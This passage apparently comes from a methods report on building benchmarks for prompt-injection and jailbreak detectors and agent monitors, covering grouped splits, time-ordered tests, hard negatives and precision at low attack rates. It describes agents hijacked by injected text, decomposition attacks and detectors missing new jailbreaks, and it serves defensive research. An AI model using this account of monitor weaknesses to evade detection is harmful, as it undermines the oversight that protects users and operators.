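All four models in the worked design face the same attacks, but the attacks don't succeed equally often on each model. In Kale and Vishwanath's runs with one attack template, agents carried out the attacker's task in 9% to 30% of cases, depending on the model. At those rates, the 4,800 injected runs would yield between 432 and 1,440 hijacks.

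Suppose the four models are hijacked 9%, 15%, 20% and 30% of the time. They then produce 108, 180, 240 and 360 hijacked runs, but 480 clean runs each. Ranking runs by model alone would give an AUROC of 0.61, even though the researchers collected everything symmetrically. Weighting the hijacked runs so that each model counts equally returns the AUROC to exactly 0.5. Tasks are worth correcting in the same way, because some are easier to hijack than others.

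Runs in which the agent resisted an attack need their own class. Without one, a detector can score well by finding injected text, regardless of what the agent did next. Pinjari and Saint-Germain noted that no earlier benchmark of attacks on live agents had released such a class as labelled traces.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, built their comparison around that class. Their roughly 6,200 traces cover prompt injections and decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. For injections, they cut 947 recorded AgentDojo runs just after the agent had received the attacker's text, then had one model write up to three continuations of each. The agent serves both the attacker and the user in 938 continuations, serves only the attacker in 943, and refuses the attacker and finishes the user's task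 in 947. For decomposition attacks, they matched each of 548 harmful traces with three others that begin the same way but end in a refusal.

Since the injected text is in both classes, a monitor can no longer separate them by detecting it. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation had an AUROC of 0.52 on injections, while the monitors that Pramod and colleagues propose, which judge the agent's actions, reached 0.99. This result is much more informative than a high score against clean runs. But the 0.99 may be too high, because the model wrote each type of continuation under a different instruction, including one never to mention the attacker's task after completing it. Separate instructions for each class left traces throughout AgentDrift. In the worked design, the agents decide for themselves whether to obey the injected text, so there are no such instructions.

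### Splits that each take away one cue

A grouped split keeps all examples that share some property on the same side. Which property to use depends on the shortcut under suspicion.

| Property | Shortcut that the split blocks | Groups in the worked design |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Recognising a request in a new wording | 40 attacker goals, each with its six wordings |
| Near-duplicate cluster | Recalling a lightly edited copy | Attack or look-alike texts that share most of their words |
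| Template | Recognising a fixed wrapper | Eight formats |
| Task | Memorising a task's usual tools and arguments | 120 tasks, each with all its runs |
| Tool | Relying on familiar tool names | Four applications, with 12 tools in common |
| Generator | Recognising a writer's or a model's style | Six writers and four models |
| Date | Relying on features of one period | A second collection some months later |

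Clusters have to be built from the whole dataset before it is split. If text A nearly duplicates B, and B nearly duplicates C, all three belong in the same cluster, even when A and C look quite different. Repeated requests have to be grouped before the split too. Among the source pairs for *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, 1,184 harmful and 1,694 harmless requests occur more than once.

Splitting by task matters most when a detector can memorise details, as Zavrak's metadata detector apparently did on RAS-Eval. On AgentDrift, testing on new tasks and new worlds made no clear difference, even though 99.3% of the traces in the standard test set share a world with the training data. A grouped split can't stop a detector from using a cue that all groups share, such as template words from one generator.

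In the worked design, holding out an application removes 12 tools but keeps the 12 common ones. This is closer to ordinary use than AgentDrift's fully separate tool sets. The researchers should report tool coverage for every split, because coverage can change which detector ranks best.

Holding out a fifth of the tasks, one of the four models and one of the six writers together would leave 1/120 of the injected runs in the test data, or 40 runs with perhaps 4 to 12 hijacks. Rotating through all 120 combinations would test every run once, but it would mean training the detector 120 times. Separate splits for tasks, models and writers require less training and also show which change caused a drop in performance.

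### Time order

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, tested detectors in date order on 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023. They recovered old versions of a website where users voted on jailbreaks, and found 76 reusable jailbreaks there. For each day they drew ten, half with probability proportional to net votes and half according to how fast they were gaining votes, to imitate both people who use well-known jailbreaks and people who follow the latest trick. About 900 more jailbreaks came from other forums, after the researchers relabelled the data by hand. They added a different harmful request to each jailbreak that lacked one, so that a detector couldn't memorise the requests.

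A detector trained on the first month of data and never retrained missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 95.8% over the whole test period. Retraining every week raised this to 99.7%, whether the new labels came from people or from the detector's own predictions. With only one week of initial data, however, the self-labelling detector couldn't reach a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

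These losses are small, but the dataset may understate them. With 3,000 draws from 76 jailbreaks, each one repeats about 39 times on average, and a popular one can be drawn again months later. Many of the "later" attacks may be old jailbreaks with a new request attached. Results for jailbreaks that first appeared after the training month would better measure how well the detector handles new attacks. When Piet and colleagues tried two automated attack methods that weren't in the dataset, their retrained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the attacks that produced harmful answers.

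Splitting by time order also leaves the collection confound in place. The benign prompts come from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, but only 54 of the jailbreaks do, so a rule that used only the source would be right about 99.8% of the time. Piet and colleagues matched the dates of the two classes, which removes the fault that Pendlebury and colleagues found in Android malware data. The second collection in the worked design would also match the dates, with new clean runs as well as new attack texts and current models.

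### Data that resemble deployment

A provider that screens all its traffic sees far more ordinary chat than documents with planted instructions. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) therefore includes both ordinary chat and prompts that an application assembles from an instruction and some outside data. It treats chat as free of injections, because users are unlikely to attack themselves. A detector can therefore label chat correctly in this benchmark just by recognising it as chat, but this would also work in deployment if the assumption holds.

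Jacob and colleagues made many of the attacks by inserting instructions into examples from datasets that also supply benign text, which is a simple form of matching. The training and evaluation data come from different datasets and use different phrases to introduce the planted instruction, ten in training and eleven in evaluation. They also added one to three line breaks at three places in each training prompt, which would make a shortcut like the blank lines in the invented example unreliable.

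| Detector | AUROC | Attacks caught at 1% false positives | At 0.1% | At 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their detector, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |
| Prompt Guard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% | 4.3% |

Prompt Guard has the higher AUROC of the two older detectors, but InjecGuard catches more attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. Meta had reported that Prompt Guard caught 71% of attacks at that rate on Meta's own data, so Prompt Guard lost most of its recall when the benchmark changed.

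The new detector's results are good evidence that it transfers to unfamiliar datasets, with two reservations. Much of both the training and the evaluation data uses the same four ways of inserting an attack. Jacob and colleagues also chose the thresholds on the evaluation data, and say they should have used the validation data. If half of the 24,000 or so evaluation examples were benign, a false-positive rate of 0.05% would be based on about six false alarms.

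### Checks before release

The first check is a set of blind baselines, built with a serious effort to solve the benchmark. For the worked design, these would include word counts over the whole trace, a classifier given only positions and lengths, and rules that use only the model, task or writer. Each baseline should be scored separately against every kind of negative. A pooled score would have hidden that the seven-number baseline looked nearly perfect against other moments but weak against clean twins. A rule based on the model alone should score 0.5 after weighting. Word counts have no such target score, so someone has to read the words with the largest weights and judge whether they are evidence of an attack.

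The researchers next train a classifier to name the source, as in Fomin's test, but within one class at a time, because a classifier that sees both classes may identify a source partly by recognising its attacks. Training only on clean runs can show whether the four models are distinguishable, and training only on injected runs can show whether the six writers are. High accuracy is acceptable only if each source supplies both classes in equal proportion. The researchers can then give the detector only the predicted source and check whether it predicts the label better than chance.

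An evaluation should report results for every held-out group, because an average hides differences as large as those between Fomin's datasets. Averaging can also hide differences between models. In Kale and Vishwanath's new applications, with 5% of clean twins flagged, matched training data clearly helped on two models, made little difference on a third and slightly hurt on two others. The sixth model's probes were weak whether or not the training data was matched. The number of groups also limits how certain the result can be. Four held-out applications provide only four tests of transfer to a new application, however many of the 9,600 runs each contains.

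### Precision when attacks are rare

Half the examples in a benchmark may be attacks, but in deployment nearly all sessions are harmless. Let π be the share of sessions with an attack, R the recall and F the false-positive rate. In a large number of sessions, the detector correctly flags a share πR and wrongly flags a share (1 − π)F, so

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Abbasi and colleagues apply this to the logistic regression with tool counts, which had an AUROC of 0.879 on AgentDrift. At its training threshold, R is 0.771 and F is 0.192. With π = 0.02, precision is 0.0154 / (0.0154 + 0.1882), or 0.076. Out of 1,000 sessions, 20 would be hijacked, and the detector would find about 15 of them. It would also raise 188 false alarms, roughly 12 for each hijacked session it found.

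| Attack rate | Precision of the same detector |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.31 |
| 2% | 0.076 |
| 0.1% | 0.004 |

For a precision of one half, the false-positive rate F must equal πR / (1 − π), which is 1.6% at an attack rate of 2% and 0.08% at a rate of 0.1%. A benchmark needs enough harmless runs to measure rates this low. If a detector flags none of n independent harmless runs, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence). The 1,920 clean runs in the worked design could at best confirm a rate below 0.16%, and confirming 0.08% would take about 3,900. Because several runs share a task, they are not fully independent, so even more would be needed.

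Even at a fixed attack rate, precision depends on which harmless examples the benchmark contains. The same detector flagged 11.8% of AgentDrift's benign traces but 38.7% of its hard negatives.

| Harmless traces in the test | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|
| Benign only | 0.117 |
| 27% hard negatives | 0.076 |
| Hard negatives only | 0.039 |

Designers can thus change the headline figure threefold by changing the mix of negatives, even if the detector stays the same. Nobody knows what share of sessions in a given deployment are alarming but harmless until someone measures it, so a benchmark should report the false-positive rate for each kind of negative. Operators can then weight those rates by the mix in their own deployment.

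AlignmentCheck, the monitor that did so well on AgentDojo, would also have low precision if attacks were rare. With its own decision rule and a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 0.096 with Llama and 0.32 with Claude on AgentDojo, and 0.073 with Llama and 0.054 with Claude on AgentDrift. Pramod and colleagues avoid F1 because it depends on the attack rate, and instead report recall with the false positive rate limited to 10%. That limit is loose for rare attacks, since a monitor that caught every attack with a 10% false positive rate would have a precision of only 0.17 at a 2% attack rate.

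Abbasi and colleagues found such omissions when they audited eleven evaluations of methods for detecting compromised or abnormal agents. In test sets with both classes, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples. The logistic regression above would have a precision of 0.44 at about the lowest share and 0.96 at the highest. None of the evaluations varied the share, and only four reported a measure that doesn't depend on a single threshold. Six included neither a test on another benchmark nor a within-target control, and the other five included them only in part. The evaluations came from targeted searches rather than a systematic review, so the exact counts matter less than the pattern.

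Only one of the eleven evaluations included attackers who adapt to the detector. Passing every test in this section would not show that a detector can resist such attackers.

### Where to spend a limited budget

The most useful checks also take the least compute. A word-count classifier and a classifier trained on positions and lengths need no GPUs, and researchers can compute results by group and precision at several attack rates from the scores they already have. Grouped splits require one extra round of training per group, which takes little compute for a probe but a lot for a large fine-tuned model.

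New runs are the main expense. The worked design needs 9,600, far fewer than the 23,000 or so per model that Kale and Vishwanath collected. Their results suggest starting with ordinary clean runs, which alone reduced false alarms on clean twins from 57% to 26%. Exact twins improved on this by only four points. Look-alikes had an effect that neither of the others had, so they are the better type to add next if real traffic contains harmless text in the same formats.

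Adding more hard negatives from the same templates is clearly the weakest of the three options. On *PIDS-Bench*, training with up to 419 of them removed false alarms on curated, template-like prompts but not on 872 harmless but alarming-looking prompts from outside sources. Across five training runs of two detectors, no threshold kept false alarms on the outside prompts to 10% while holding F1 at 0.95. A few hundred harmless sessions from the operator's own traffic, labelled by hand, would probably help more than another thousand from a template. They are also the only way to find out which row of the precision table applies.
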